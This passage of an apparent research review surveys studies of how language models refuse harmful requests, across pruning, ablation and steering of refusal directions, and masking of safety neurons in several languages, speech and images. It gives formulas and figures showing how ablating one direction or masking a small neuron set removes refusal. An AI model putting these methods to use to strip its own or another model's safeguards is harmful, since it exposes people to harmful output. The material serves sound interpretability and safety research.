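In the rows without refusal pruning, every column except the refusal rate comes from tests in which the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer to get past refusal. The two kinds of pruning had opposite effects, which is good evidence that ability and refusal depend largely on different weights. The researchers also conclude that pruning harmful output leaves a model's understanding of harm largely intact. This slightly overstates the result, because the pruned Llama judged 32% of harmless requests to be harmful.

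The weights behind refusal and those behind harmful output also differ in where they sit in the model. Deleting the refusal weights in only five to seven neighboring layers removed refusal as well as deleting them everywhere, but no similarly small group of layers was enough to remove harmful output.

Safety training seems to help concentrate the ability to produce harm in a small set of weights. Orgad and colleagues compared successive training stages of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, with refusal disabled. After an early stage of fine-tuning, pruning could reduce harmful output by only 38.5% without lowering trivia accuracy by more than ten points. After the next stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, the figure was 94.1%. The pattern is less clear in Qwen2.5-14B, where pruning worked almost as well before instruction training as after it. The researchers suspect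 that Qwen's original training text already contained refusals.

Pruning also affected responses to harmless requests similar to the kinds that models learn to refuse. Llama's refusals of ordinary questions about financial advice rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. Qwen still answered most of the time, but often apologized first. The deleted weights therefore don't separate harmful content very precisely from harmless content on similar subjects.

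The effect of pruning carried over to other languages. In a test across English and nine other languages, with an added instruction designed to get past safeguards, pruning cut Llama's average harmfulness score from 0.238 to 0.001. But the researchers had not disabled refusal in this test, and pruned models refuse more, so the drop doesn't show how much of the ability the languages share.

#### Different weights for emergent misalignment

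Orgad and colleagues used the same method to study emergent misalignment from three kinds of training data: bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. Before fine-tuning a model on one kind, they deleted weights chosen using either that kind of data or another. Either choice often reduced later misbehavior outside the training topic, though the model still learned to give the bad advice. Deleting the weights for answering harmful requests reduced this misbehavior much less. Emergent misalignment and harmful compliance thus each seem to spread between subjects through shared weights, but these weights seem largely different for the two, so evidence that one spreads is only weak evidence about the other.

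### Adding category-specific signals

The third approach looks at activations. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, wanted to know whether anything specific to a category matters once the general signal of harm is gone. For each of eleven categories, they wrote 100 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. The difference between the average activations for the two gives a category vector. They calculated a general harm vector in the same way from pairs covering all the categories, scaled it to length one, and subtracted its share from each category vector:

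remainder = category vector − (category vector · general direction) × general direction

For example, if the general direction is (1, 0) and a category vector is (3, 2), the remainder is (0, 2). It points at a right angle to the general direction, so it contains none of the general signal at that layer.

They then added each remainder to the activations for harmless requests in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. This sometimes made the models judge the harmless requests to be harmful, and sometimes made them refuse the requests. The remainders for hate and for adult content changed judgments most in all three models, while several others had little or no effect. The ranking of categories by their effect on judgments was nearly the same in each pair of models, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. The rankings for refusal agreed less well, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.80.

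Judging a request to be harmful did not always lead to refusal. In Qwen, the hate remainder raised the share of harmless requests judged harmful by 60.6 points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of them. The remainder for illegal activity raised that share by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%. This is another sign that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps, and it suggests that some kinds of harm are more strongly linked to refusal than others.

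Park and colleagues also found that adding a remainder at one layer usually made the activations at later layers more similar to the general harm direction, and more so than adding random directions did. The remainders may therefore cause refusal by feeding into the general signal, which would make them separate inputs to one mechanism rather than a separate small mechanism for each category.

The remainders may carry the topic of a request as well as its harmfulness. One of the pairs contrasts growing cannabis with growing tomatoes, so part of the difference between its activations comes from the crop. Topics are easy to find in activations. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognize ten categories of harm. It ranked a request from a given category above one from outside it 89% to 97% of the time, depending on the category. Even at the first layer the average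 was 90%, which suggests that much of this information comes directly from the words.

Park and colleagues added remainders but did not remove them. Their results show that a category-specific signal can cause some refusal of harmless requests, but not that models rely on it to refuse harmful ones. If a model complied with hateful requests after the hate remainder was removed but still refused to help with fraud, that would be much stronger evidence of separate parts.

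### Can removal stay within one category?

The three approaches suggest that safeguards have a large shared part and smaller parts specific to each kind of harm. The evidence for the shared part is stronger, although only the reward training tested it by removing refusal. Pruning showed instead that different kinds of harmful output share weights. The evidence for category-specific parts is mainly the privacy exception and the remainders, and each has other plausible explanations. All three studies used only typed requests, so they don't show whether training a model to answer typed requests about fraud would affect its refusal of requests about violence made through pictures or speech.

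*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides the best evidence that removal can be partly contained. The researchers trained models to stop refusing requests about a single concept, a form of unlearning aimed at refusal instead of knowledge. The models refused such requests much less often, but their behavior also got worse in other areas, which tended to be those where the model's activations overlapped more with those for the target concept. This fits a refusal mechanism with both shared and specific parts better than a single mechanism that fails everywhere at once.

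The researchers then added examples from the affected areas to the training. This largely restored the models' behavior there, though not always fully, while refusal of the target concept stayed lower than before. A model can therefore be trained to lose much of its refusal of one kind of harm and keep most of the rest, so refusal can't depend only on a general signal of harm that is the same for every subject.

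This result doesn't show how refusal was organized before the training. The added examples may have taught the models to distinguish between kinds of harm in a way they hadn't previously done when refusing. The models could also have used a single refusal step for every kind of harm, with training weakening only the connection between the target concept and that step. Without the added examples, training also weakened refusal of other harms, so a developer who removes one refusal on purpose should expect to weaken others.

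## Interventions on activations: does one refusal direction serve all inputs?

Interventions on activations are more precise than fine-tuning, which can disable several mechanisms at once. Researchers leave the weights unchanged and alter one component of the vectors that the model computes as it processes a request. If altering a component found with English requests also changes refusal in Korean or in speech, refusal there must depend at least partly on the same component.

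### Removing and adding a direction

As a formula, the refusal direction is:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Researchers scale r to length one, written r̂. Two operations use it, where x is an activation and α sets the strength:

ablation: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

steering: x′ = x + α r̂

For example, if r̂ is (1, 0) and x is (4, 3), ablation gives (0, 3), and steering with a strength of 2 gives (6, 3). Ablation is the same subtraction that Park and colleagues applied to their category vectors.

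*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found that, in English text, ablating one direction largely disabled refusal and steering with it made models refuse harmless requests. Ablation shows whether a model depends on a direction to refuse, whereas steering, as with Park and colleagues' remainders, shows only that a direction can cause refusal.

### Directions from other languages

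Wang and colleagues ablated the English refusal direction in models from four families, and compliance with harmful requests rose in all 14 languages they tested. They then extracted refusal directions from German, Chinese and Thai requests in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Ablating any of these directions raised compliance to near or above 90% in every language in which the models had refused reliably. Most of those rates had started below 30%, so a ceiling effect can't explain the result.

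Even in Yoruba, Gemma's refusals depended on the same direction. Ablating the English direction raised its compliance there from 57% to 87%, about 70% of the possible increase, and the other three directions raised it above 90%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that directions transfer only between languages with working safeguards, because refusal is hard to add or remove where a model has none. That conclusion seems too strong for Gemma, since ablation removed most of the refusal it had in Yoruba.

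The refusal direction can't only represent the opening words of a refusal, because those words differ between Korean and English, and Wang and colleagues had to compile a list of typical openings for each language. Whatever the languages share seems to come before the model chooses its words.

Ivanova found that transfer is a matter of degree in Qwen2.5-14B. These are the normalised effects of ablating each direction (the rise in compliance divided by the largest rise possible), rounded to one decimal place:

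| Source of the removed direction | Tested in English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Belarusian | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Bashkir | 0.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Tajik | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The English direction worked in every language tested, and the Belarusian one worked in all of them except Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions failed even in their own languages. The Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik but some effect in English and Belarusian, while the English direction removed most of the little refusal that existed in Tajik. If the model had a separate refusal mechanism for Tajik, a direction taken from Tajik requests should have removed refusal in Tajik without affecting English.

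A simpler explanation is that Tajik and Bashkir requests give poor estimates of a shared direction. The model rarely refuses in these languages, so its activations on harmful requests may contain little of the refusal signal. The signal also seems to appear at different depths. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one, but the two were more alike in later layers. For Tajik, similarity to the English direction peaked in earlier layers. Some of the failures may come from measuring the direction at the wrong layer.

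This evidence comes from one model, and the figures for Bashkir and Tajik depend on the few requests it initially refused. The Belarusian result is more reliable. When Ivanova ablated the English direction, a separate measure of attack success in Belarusian rose from 16% to 91%, about as much as compliance did. This suggests that most of the new answers were harmful rather than garbled text that the judge counted as compliance.

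### Safety features mixed with language

Even if languages share a refusal direction, a model may still mix its representation of safety with its representation of the request's language. Researchers can look for this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. These directions, called features, often correspond to something recognizable, such as a topic or a language.

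Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, applied sparse autoencoders to the same three models in which Wang and colleagues had ablated German, Chinese and Thai directions. For each of eight languages, they found the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted the language of the request. In the last third of the layers, the cosine similarity between each harm feature and its nearest language feature averaged 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but only about 0.1 in Gemma.

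Where the features overlapped more, changing how safely a model answered also tended to change the language it answered in. Ablating harm features for Hindi requests reduced harmful answers in all three models. Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their answers in Hindi, while Gemma continued to answer in Hindi. In another test, the researchers removed features that predicted harmless answers in Vietnamese and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. In Qwen, where the two languages' harm features were very similar, the share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. It fell by 5 points in Gemma and by less than half a point in Llama.

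Upadhyaya and Sikdar argue that overlap predicts these side effects. The pattern holds in their experiments, but they ran only a few. When they used only safety features at right angles to the language features, the model kept answering in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by 12.4% instead of 20.4%. This suggests that the safety effect partly depends on features tied to language.

This overlap does not seem to stop removal from transferring. Wang and colleagues' ablations worked in Llama and Qwen as well as in Gemma. The two studies do seem to disagree about English. Its safety features had the least in common with those of other languages, but ablating the English refusal direction removed refusal in all of them.

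Upadhyaya and Sikdar's study and the ablation studies may be measuring different things. Upadhyaya and Sikdar looked for features of potentially harmful questions that predicted a harmful answer, while a refusal direction contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones. A single direction can also combine many features, and the top five are a small part of these. Still, Upadhyaya and Sikdar's results point to a weakness in the ablation studies. Wang and colleagues translated answers into English before judging them, so their compliance rates would not show whether ablation had also changed the language of the answers.

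### Removing a text direction from speech

Foo and Lee tested whether a direction found with text also controls refusal of speech. They measured the model's leaning towards refusal from the first token of its answer:

margin = log(probability of a refusal opening) − log(probability of a compliant opening)

On harmful speech inputs, Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin was 6.85, so a refusing opening such as "I'm" was about 940 times as likely as a compliant one such as "Sure". Ablating a direction found with speech lowered the margin to −0.25, making a compliant opening slightly more likely than a refusing one.

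They then typed the same requests into the backbone, bypassing the encoder, and calculated a direction from these. Ablating this text direction while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of ablating the speech direction. On typed requests, ablating the speech direction had 73% of the effect of ablating the text direction. The two directions were closely related but not identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.76.

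The encoder and projector seem to contribute little to refusal beyond passing on the request. Ablating a direction calculated at the projector changed the margin by only 0.013, compared with 7.10 for the direction in the backbone. Setting the encoder's whole output to zero lowered the margin by 4.7, so refusal did depend on the audio. The test could have missed more complicated signals in the projector, but the result is consistent with the model refusing speech through the mechanism it learned from text.

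Every recording was a synthetic voice reading a written request word for word. The model might convert this speech into something like a transcript, which would make transfer from text easy. When the researchers paraphrased the recordings, ablation kept about 75% of its effect, so identical wording is not the main reason for the effect. But the model could also be transcribing the paraphrases internally.

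The size of the effect also depends on the harmless requests used for comparison. When Foo and Lee replaced their templated requests with naturally worded questions, the effect shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, so much of the original effect may reflect phrasing. The reduced effect was still far larger than the 0.03 change from ablating the direction in an early layer.

A large drop in the margin doesn't always lead to a harmful answer:

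| Model | Margin before | Change after ablation | Refusals turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The starting margins may explain much of this. Subtracting the change from the starting margin leaves Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 with positive margins, which favour refusal, while the other two fall below zero. The calculation is rough because the two sets of figures come from separate runs. Foo and Lee also ablated the direction one layer at a time, whereas Wang and colleagues ablated it throughout the model. The low rates are therefore weak evidence that Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 have another way to refuse.

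These answers came after ablating directions found with speech. The test of the text direction used only Qwen2.5-Omni and measured only the model's margin. It is good evidence that text and speech share a refusal signal in that model, but it doesn't show how many harmful spoken requests the model would answer with the text direction ablated.

### Removing refusal when an image is present

The evidence for images is weaker. Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026), in *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, found that ablating a text direction in the backbone weakened refusal of harmful typed requests accompanied by images or audio, while similar interventions in the encoder or projector did not. The effect also appeared when the image was harmless. Adding an image therefore did not protect refusal of typed requests from the ablation, but the test does not show that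 refusal of harmful images depends on the same direction.

On another set of 200 unsafe requests with images, Han and colleagues found that the rate of unsafe answers rose only from 3% to 15%. The low starting rate left plenty of room for an increase, but it doesn't show how often the model refused to begin with, because a model can also give a safe answer by describing the picture or misunderstanding the request.

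Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, studied refusals caused by an instruction to abstain when the answer was uncertain. Given this instruction, three vision-language models declined some harmless questions about images that they had previously answered. Suppressing a direction that separated declined questions from answered ones restored the answers. The researchers had calculated this direction from questions about images, not from harmful text, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether text safeguards extend to images.

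There appears to be no published test that ablates a text direction and then measures refusal when only the image is harmful.

### Strengthening refusal of images and video

D'Incà and colleagues did the opposite and strengthened refusal. They calculated directions from harmful and harmless text and used them to steer models that were captioning safe and unsafe images. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they amplified whatever component an activation already had along the direction:

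x′ = x + α (x · r̂) r̂

Amplification is a more informative test than adding the same amount to every activation, which could make a model refuse any image. Amplification distinguishes unsafe images from safe ones only if they already differ along the text refusal direction.

When steered at most of their layers, the first three models examined refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, but they also refused many safe images. Steering at one layer of Gemma3-4B made it refuse 96.4% of safe images. Image activations lay far along the refusal direction whatever the images showed, so amplification pushed nearly all of them towards refusal.

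To correct for this, D'Incà and colleagues showed the models randomly colored images with no other content and subtracted the average activation:

centered activation = activation − average activation on neutral images

Suppose an unsafe image has a component of 9 along the refusal direction, a safe image 7, and a neutral image 8. Without the correction, amplification pushes both the unsafe and the safe image towards refusal. The correction subtracts the neutral image's component, which leaves 1 for the unsafe image and −1 for the safe one. The full method strengthens only positive components, so it affects only the unsafe image.

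The table shows how often five models refused safe and unsafe images:

| Model | Unmodified: safe / unsafe | Steered without centering: safe / unsafe | Steered with centering: safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.1% / 18.2% | 4.0% / 26.4% | 1.3% / 43.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.1% / 0.2% | 99.2% / 97.1% | 7.3% / 68.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.5% / 11.2% | 63.9% / 72.8% | 10.3% / 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1% / 14.2% | 14.8% / 97.9% | 2.2% / 78.5% |
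| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1% / 22.9% | 5.3% / 66.4% | 0.6% / 51.1% |

Centering helps a lot in Molmo2 and InternVL3.5, which otherwise refuse safe images about as often as unsafe ones, and it also helps in Gemma3. In the two Qwen models, the text direction already separates safe images from unsafe ones well without centering. Centering reduces these models' refusals of safe images, but it reduces their refusals of unsafe images more.

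Steering had little effect on general ability in four of the models, but Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. D'Incà and colleagues understate this loss by describing it as modest over-refusal.

The same text directions also increased refusal of unsafe videos paired with harmless-looking questions. The rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL and from 26.2% to 78.2% in Qwen3.5, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5. These figures cover only unsafe videos, so they don't measure how often the steered models would refuse safe ones.

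LLaVA-1.5-13B had weak text safeguards, refusing only 33 of the 100 harmful text requests, but D'Incà and colleagues calculated a usable refusal direction from those 33. Steering with it raised the model's refusal of unsafe images by 28 points without causing it to refuse safe ones. A small number of refusals is therefore probably not enough to explain why Ivanova's Bashkir and Tajik directions failed.

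These results show that information about harm in images reaches the backbone in a form that partly matches the text direction. They do not show that removing the text direction would remove refusal of images, because a model could refuse unsafe images through a separate mechanism and still respond to an artificially strengthened text signal.

#### Shifted or squeezed together

Images could weaken refusal by shifting all activations along the refusal direction, or by bringing harmful and harmless inputs closer together. Subtracting a constant can correct only the shift. In the example above, the unsafe and safe images are two units apart both before and after centering. D'Incà and colleagues report that centering improves separation, but they measure separation with cosine similarity, which depends on the activations' lengths as well as the distance between them. Removing a large component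 common to all images changes those lengths. The improvement therefore shows that the shared component had been masking an existing difference.

*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports that images and other non-text inputs shift activations in a way that reduces the separation along the refusal direction. Larger shifts were associated with weaker separation and more successful attacks. Counteracting the shift restored the separation and improved safety.

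A constant correction can't increase the separation at the layer where researchers apply it, but it can change what later layers compute. The study reports a similar effect, in which the corrected models regained their ability to recognize and refuse harmful inputs as processing continued. If so, images hinder the models' ability to recognize harm but don't destroy it.

### Uneven recognition and a shared refusal step

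These findings suggest that models recognize harm unevenly across languages and modalities but share one refusal step, as in the mixed account raised earlier. Roh and colleagues similarly distinguished recognition from refusal in audio models. If this account is right, removing a refusal direction found in a language with strong safeguards should remove refusal elsewhere, as it did in the text models. Unsafe requests that a model answers should also have activations less distinct from those of harmless requests, and moving these activations towards refusal should make the model refuse.

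#### Are harmful requests less distinct?

Wang and colleagues measured how distinct the two kinds of request were with silhouette scores. A score near 1 means that activations form tight, well-separated groups, while a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. The table gives the score for each language, followed by the rate at which the unmodified model complied with harmful requests:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
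|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50, 1.9% | 0.39, 9.6% | 0.31, 0.4% |
| German | 0.22, 3.5% | 0.24, 13.5% | 0.29, 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23, 11.9% | 0.20, 14.9% | 0.28, 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24, 10.0% | 0.21, 21.0% | 0.28, 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.32, 82.9% | 0.29, 74.0% | 0.23, 56.6% |

All three models separate requests best in English, where they also comply least. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has the second-highest separation score and by far the highest compliance. Llama's results in German and Yoruba are especially hard to reconcile with the mixed account, because Llama appears to separate requests better in Yoruba but refuses far more of them in German.

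Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group is poorly separated from the harmless requests. This is possible, but then the score is not a reliable test. The score also counts differences in every direction, while the mixed account concerns differences that the refusal step can use. A measure of separation along the refusal direction alone would be more relevant.

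Ivanova's scores fit the account better. They fall from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir, nearly the reverse order of the compliance rates. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because it covers only five languages in one model.

#### Does moving requests towards refusal work?

In the models Wang and colleagues studied, the activations for harmful requests that the models answered lay between those for harmless requests and those for harmful requests they refused. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between the answered and refused harmful requests. Subtracting this difference from the activations for answered requests made the models refuse nearly all of them, while adding it to the activations for refused requests stopped the models from refusing 20% to 70% of them.

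Steering with the English refusal direction also reduced compliance with harmful requests in languages with weak safeguards. Gemma's compliance in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%. In Ivanova's experiment, compliance fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Ivanova emphasizes that these effects are only partial, compared with a fall from 24% to 1% in Belarusian. But the steered model refused more than half of the harmful Tajik requests, so its refusal mechanism can work on requests in Tajik.

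These language experiments report the effect only on harmful requests. Pushing activations far enough along the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests too, so these experiments show that the refusal step works in those languages, but not that the model can recognize harm in them. D'Incà and colleagues' comparison of safe and unsafe images is better evidence about recognition, because the same intervention affected the two differently.

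#### How images reach the refusal step

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for a refusal signal in three older vision-language models. They measured how strongly the activations at each layer pointed towards words such as "sorry" and "cannot", rather than subtracting average activations. The signal was weaker and appeared later for disguised requests than for direct ones, and later still when the disguised requests included generated images. Attacks succeeded more often when the signal appeared later.

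On two image benchmarks, the signal still ranked an unsafe request above a safe one between 76% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. The models were therefore computing something related to refusal, even when it was too weak to stop them from answering. Disguised wording also delayed the signal in requests without an image, so images account for only part of the delay.

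Harmful text in an image seems to trigger refusal more easily than a harmful picture does. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* paired harmful images with harmless typed questions. Nine of the ten models refused fewer than 26% of these pairs when the images were pictures, whereas refusal rates ranged from 10% to 60% when the images contained harmful text. Lingua-SafetyBench, however, had found more compliance when harmful images contained words. Both results make sense if words help the model understand the request, since a model has to understand a request to either recognize it as harmful or carry it out.

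Other results are harder to fit into the mixed account. The unmodified models that D'Incà and colleagues studied refused almost no safe images and fewer than a quarter of unsafe ones, even though image activations lay far along the text direction. If refusal depended only on how far an activation lies along that direction, the models should have refused most images. *MMAligner*, by contrast, found that unsafe images mostly fell short of the boundary for refusal in its models.

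Adding a blank image made LLaVA-1.5-7B answer many typed requests it would otherwise have refused, but made Qwen3-VL-2B refuse more often. The refusal step may apply a different threshold when an image is present, or it may use information beyond this one direction. Both explanations are compatible with the mixed account, but under either one, a single measurement along the text direction can't predict whether a model will refuse an image.

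#### A shared decision or a shared way out

Ablation can also make mechanisms look more unified than they are. A model might have separate mechanisms that determine whether it refuses text and images, but a shared final step that produces the refusal. Ablating that step would stop both kinds of refusal even though the earlier mechanisms are separate.

This is a particular problem for comparisons between modalities. A model answers an English question in English text whether the question is typed, spoken or shown in an image, so even separate decisions to refuse would have to produce the same words. The results across languages are stronger evidence for a shared decision, because the refusals are in different languages. Whether inputs share a decision or only a final step hardly matters to someone trying to remove safeguards, since disabling the shared final step would be enough.

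A direct test for images would ablate the refusal direction found from text in a model that refuses harmful pictures even when the typed question is neutral. Suitable models seem to exist, since refusal of harmful pictures paired with a neutral question ranged from 10% to 93% across the models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* If ablation made the models near the top of that range answer, their refusal of pictures would depend on the direction they use for text. If they still refused pictures but complied with harmful typed requests, that would be the clearest evidence so far of a separate mechanism for refusing pictures.

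## Switching off neurons shared by languages and modalities

A refusal direction is a pattern across a whole activation vector, so ablating it does not show which parts of a model produce refusal. Some researchers look for those parts by switching off (masking) individual neurons and measuring how many more harmful requests the model answers. If the neurons that matter for refusing English requests also matter for Korean ones, or for pictures, masking them should weaken refusal in all of these.

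### How researchers find safety neurons

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which turns the activation vector into a longer vector and then back into one of the original length. A neuron is one number in the longer vector. It adds its own fixed output vector to the result, multiplied by the neuron's activation. The studies of multimodal models below therefore score a neuron on a set of requests like this:

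importance = size of average activation × length of output vector

For example, a neuron with an average activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.5 scores 1.0, while one with an average activation of 0.4 and an output vector of length 3 scores 1.2.

Neurons that handle grammar also score highly on harmful requests, so the researchers rank neurons on harmless requests too and discard those near the top of both rankings. They call the remaining high scorers on harmful requests safety neurons. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, put these at less than 1% of a model's parameters. The researchers repeat the search for each language or modality and count the neurons found in every search as shared.

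The subtraction may leave some neurons that have little to do with safety. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that more than 90% of the neurons that ranked highest on harmless requests also ranked highest on harmful ones. The few left after the subtraction could include neurons that narrowly missed the cut-off for harmless requests. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) also reports that neurons chosen by scoring the effect of removing each one were not effective in its causal test. Zhang and colleagues choose neurons in a similar way, so their evidence depends on what happens when they mask those neurons.

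### English and other languages

Zhang and colleagues studied text requests to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. They looked for safety neurons in the attention part of each layer, which moves information between tokens. They then masked either all of a language's safety neurons or only those it shared with English.

In a follow-up, *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for pathways, meaning links between safety neurons in the feed-forward networks of neighboring layers. They linked two neurons if they were active together more consistently on harmful requests than on harmless ones, or if changing one clearly changed the other. They masked a pathway by setting its neurons to their average activations on harmless requests.

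The table shows how many percentage points each kind of masking added to the harmful-compliance rate. Masking the same number of randomly chosen neurons or pathways changed the rate by less than three points.

| Model and test set | All safety neurons | Neurons shared with English | All pathways | Pathways shared with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 25.9 | 9.5 | 50.2 | 59.1 |
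| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 32.6 | 11.9 | 33.5 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 36.8 | 6.3 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 36.0 | 5.7 | 17.2 | 9.8 |

Masking the shared neurons produced between a sixth and a little over a third of the effect of masking all safety neurons. These figures don't support Zhang and colleagues' description of the two effects as comparable. The fractions are rough because the averages behind them cover slightly different languages, but most of the damage seems to come from neurons that a language does not share with English. The set of shared neurons also differs from one language to the next.

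Masking the shared pathways had a much larger effect. In Qwen3-8B, it raised compliance even more than masking all the pathways, although the full set includes the shared ones. Some of the other pathways may help the model write harmful answers, so masking them too would partly offset the loss of refusal. This is plausible because, in Orgad and colleagues' pruning results, the ability to write harmful answers and refusal depended largely on different weights. A minority of the pathways accounts for most of the increase in compliance. When Miao and colleagues tightened one selection rule until well under half of the original pathways remained, masking these still brought Qwen3-8B's compliance to 77%, compared with 79% for the original set.

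Both studies found that English shares something with other languages that matters for refusal, but they differ on how much is shared. They examined different parts of each layer and different sets of languages, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

### Languages and images together

In *One Anchor for All*, Shi and colleagues looked for neurons shared across languages and modalities. They used harmless image-text pairs and both halves of Lingua-SafetyBench, one with harmful images and the other with harmful text. In each of six languages, they kept the safety neurons that appeared for both harmful images and harmful text.

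A neuron then counted as shared across languages if it passed this test in English and in at least one of Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Spanish. The shared set may therefore contain no neuron that passed in all six languages. Requiring neurons to pass in all six could have left too few to train.

The table shows the results of masking in Qwen3-VL-8B, with compliance rates averaged over ten languages. The last two columns show scores on MMMU and on MGSM, which tests mathematics in several languages.

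| Neurons masked | Compliance, harm mainly in image | Compliance, harm mainly in text | MMMU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.71% | 19.57% | 50.89% | 67.66% |
| Random | 28.33% | 20.31% | 49.56% | 64.51% |
| Shared by modalities, specific to a language | 34.76% | 26.44% | 51.89% | 68.69% |
| Shared by modalities and languages | 50.44% | 50.98% | 50.67% | 66.74% |

Masking the shared neurons produced 28% of the possible increase for harmful images and 39% for harmful text. The model's general abilities hardly changed, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the increase. The random neurons matched the shared ones in number and layer. The paper doesn't describe such matching for the language-specific neurons, so their effect could be weaker partly because fewer of them were masked.

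The best evidence of sharing comes from Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian, the four languages that Shi and colleagues did not use to choose the neurons. When they repeated the masking in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Gemma-3-4B, compliance rose substantially in all ten languages, a result the selection method could not have guaranteed for these four. Masking random or language-specific neurons again did little.

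The evidence about modalities has no such check, because the researchers used both kinds of harm to choose the neurons. Every input also contained both an image and text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same neurons matter when someone types a harmful request without an image.

### Adding speech

In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-Omni and VITA-1.5 for safety neurons using text alone, text with images and text with audio, and kept only the neurons that appeared in all three sets. Masking these neurons raised average compliance on Omni-SafetyBench from 29.1% to 45.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 27.7% to 46.5% in VITA-1.5. Masking random neurons raised it by at most 1.3 points.

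The average covers many combinations of modalities, and the results could differ greatly between them. Before masking, Qwen2.5-Omni complied with only 1.8% of text-only requests. Masking all the neurons found with text raised this to 28.8%. Yu and colleagues report only the average for the shared neurons, so the increase from masking those could come mostly from requests with images or sound.

### How much the sets overlap

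An earlier study of vision-language models, from April 2026, measured the overlap directly. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, found these overlaps in Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Sets compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| French, Spanish and German | About 55–60% |
| Chinese and European languages | About 30–40% |
| Harm in image and harm in text, same language | About 70–80% |

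Safety neurons thus seem to depend more on the language of a request than on whether the harm is in the image or the text. However, the method may inflate all of these figures. While searching for safety neurons, the researchers told the model that the input was harmful and that it must refuse, and neurons that respond to this instruction could appear in every set. The paper also gives no baseline from a harmless task, like the one Poppi and colleagues used for weights.

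Shared neurons can have a large effect even when the overlap is only partial. In the April study, masking all the safety neurons raised compliance to 51.23% for harmful images and 58.44% for harmful text. *One Anchor for All* used the same unmodified model, with the same starting rates, and masking only the shared neurons raised compliance to 50.44% for images and 50.98% for text. The shared neurons therefore had nearly the full effect for images and about four-fifths of it for text. The two studies used different cut-offs, so the later set of neurons is not simply a subset of the earlier one.

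This is a much larger share than Zhang and colleagues found in text models, which may be partly because the two papers define shared neurons differently. Zhang and colleagues masked only the neurons that one language shared with English, while *One Anchor for All* combined the neurons that English shared with any of five languages.

### Training only the shared neurons

If shared neurons support refusal in every language, strengthening them with English data should improve refusal in other languages. Shi and colleagues tested this by training only the shared neurons, about 0.03% of each model's parameters, on English examples of safe answers. As a control, they trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons on the same data. The table gives compliance rates averaged over all ten languages, and over the four that were not used to find or train the neurons.

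| Model | Harm mainly in | Before | Random neurons trained | Shared neurons trained | Unseen languages, before | Unseen languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Image | 30.1% | 17.7% | 4.9% | 30.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Text | 29.3% | 14.5% | 5.6% | 33.0% | 5.5% |
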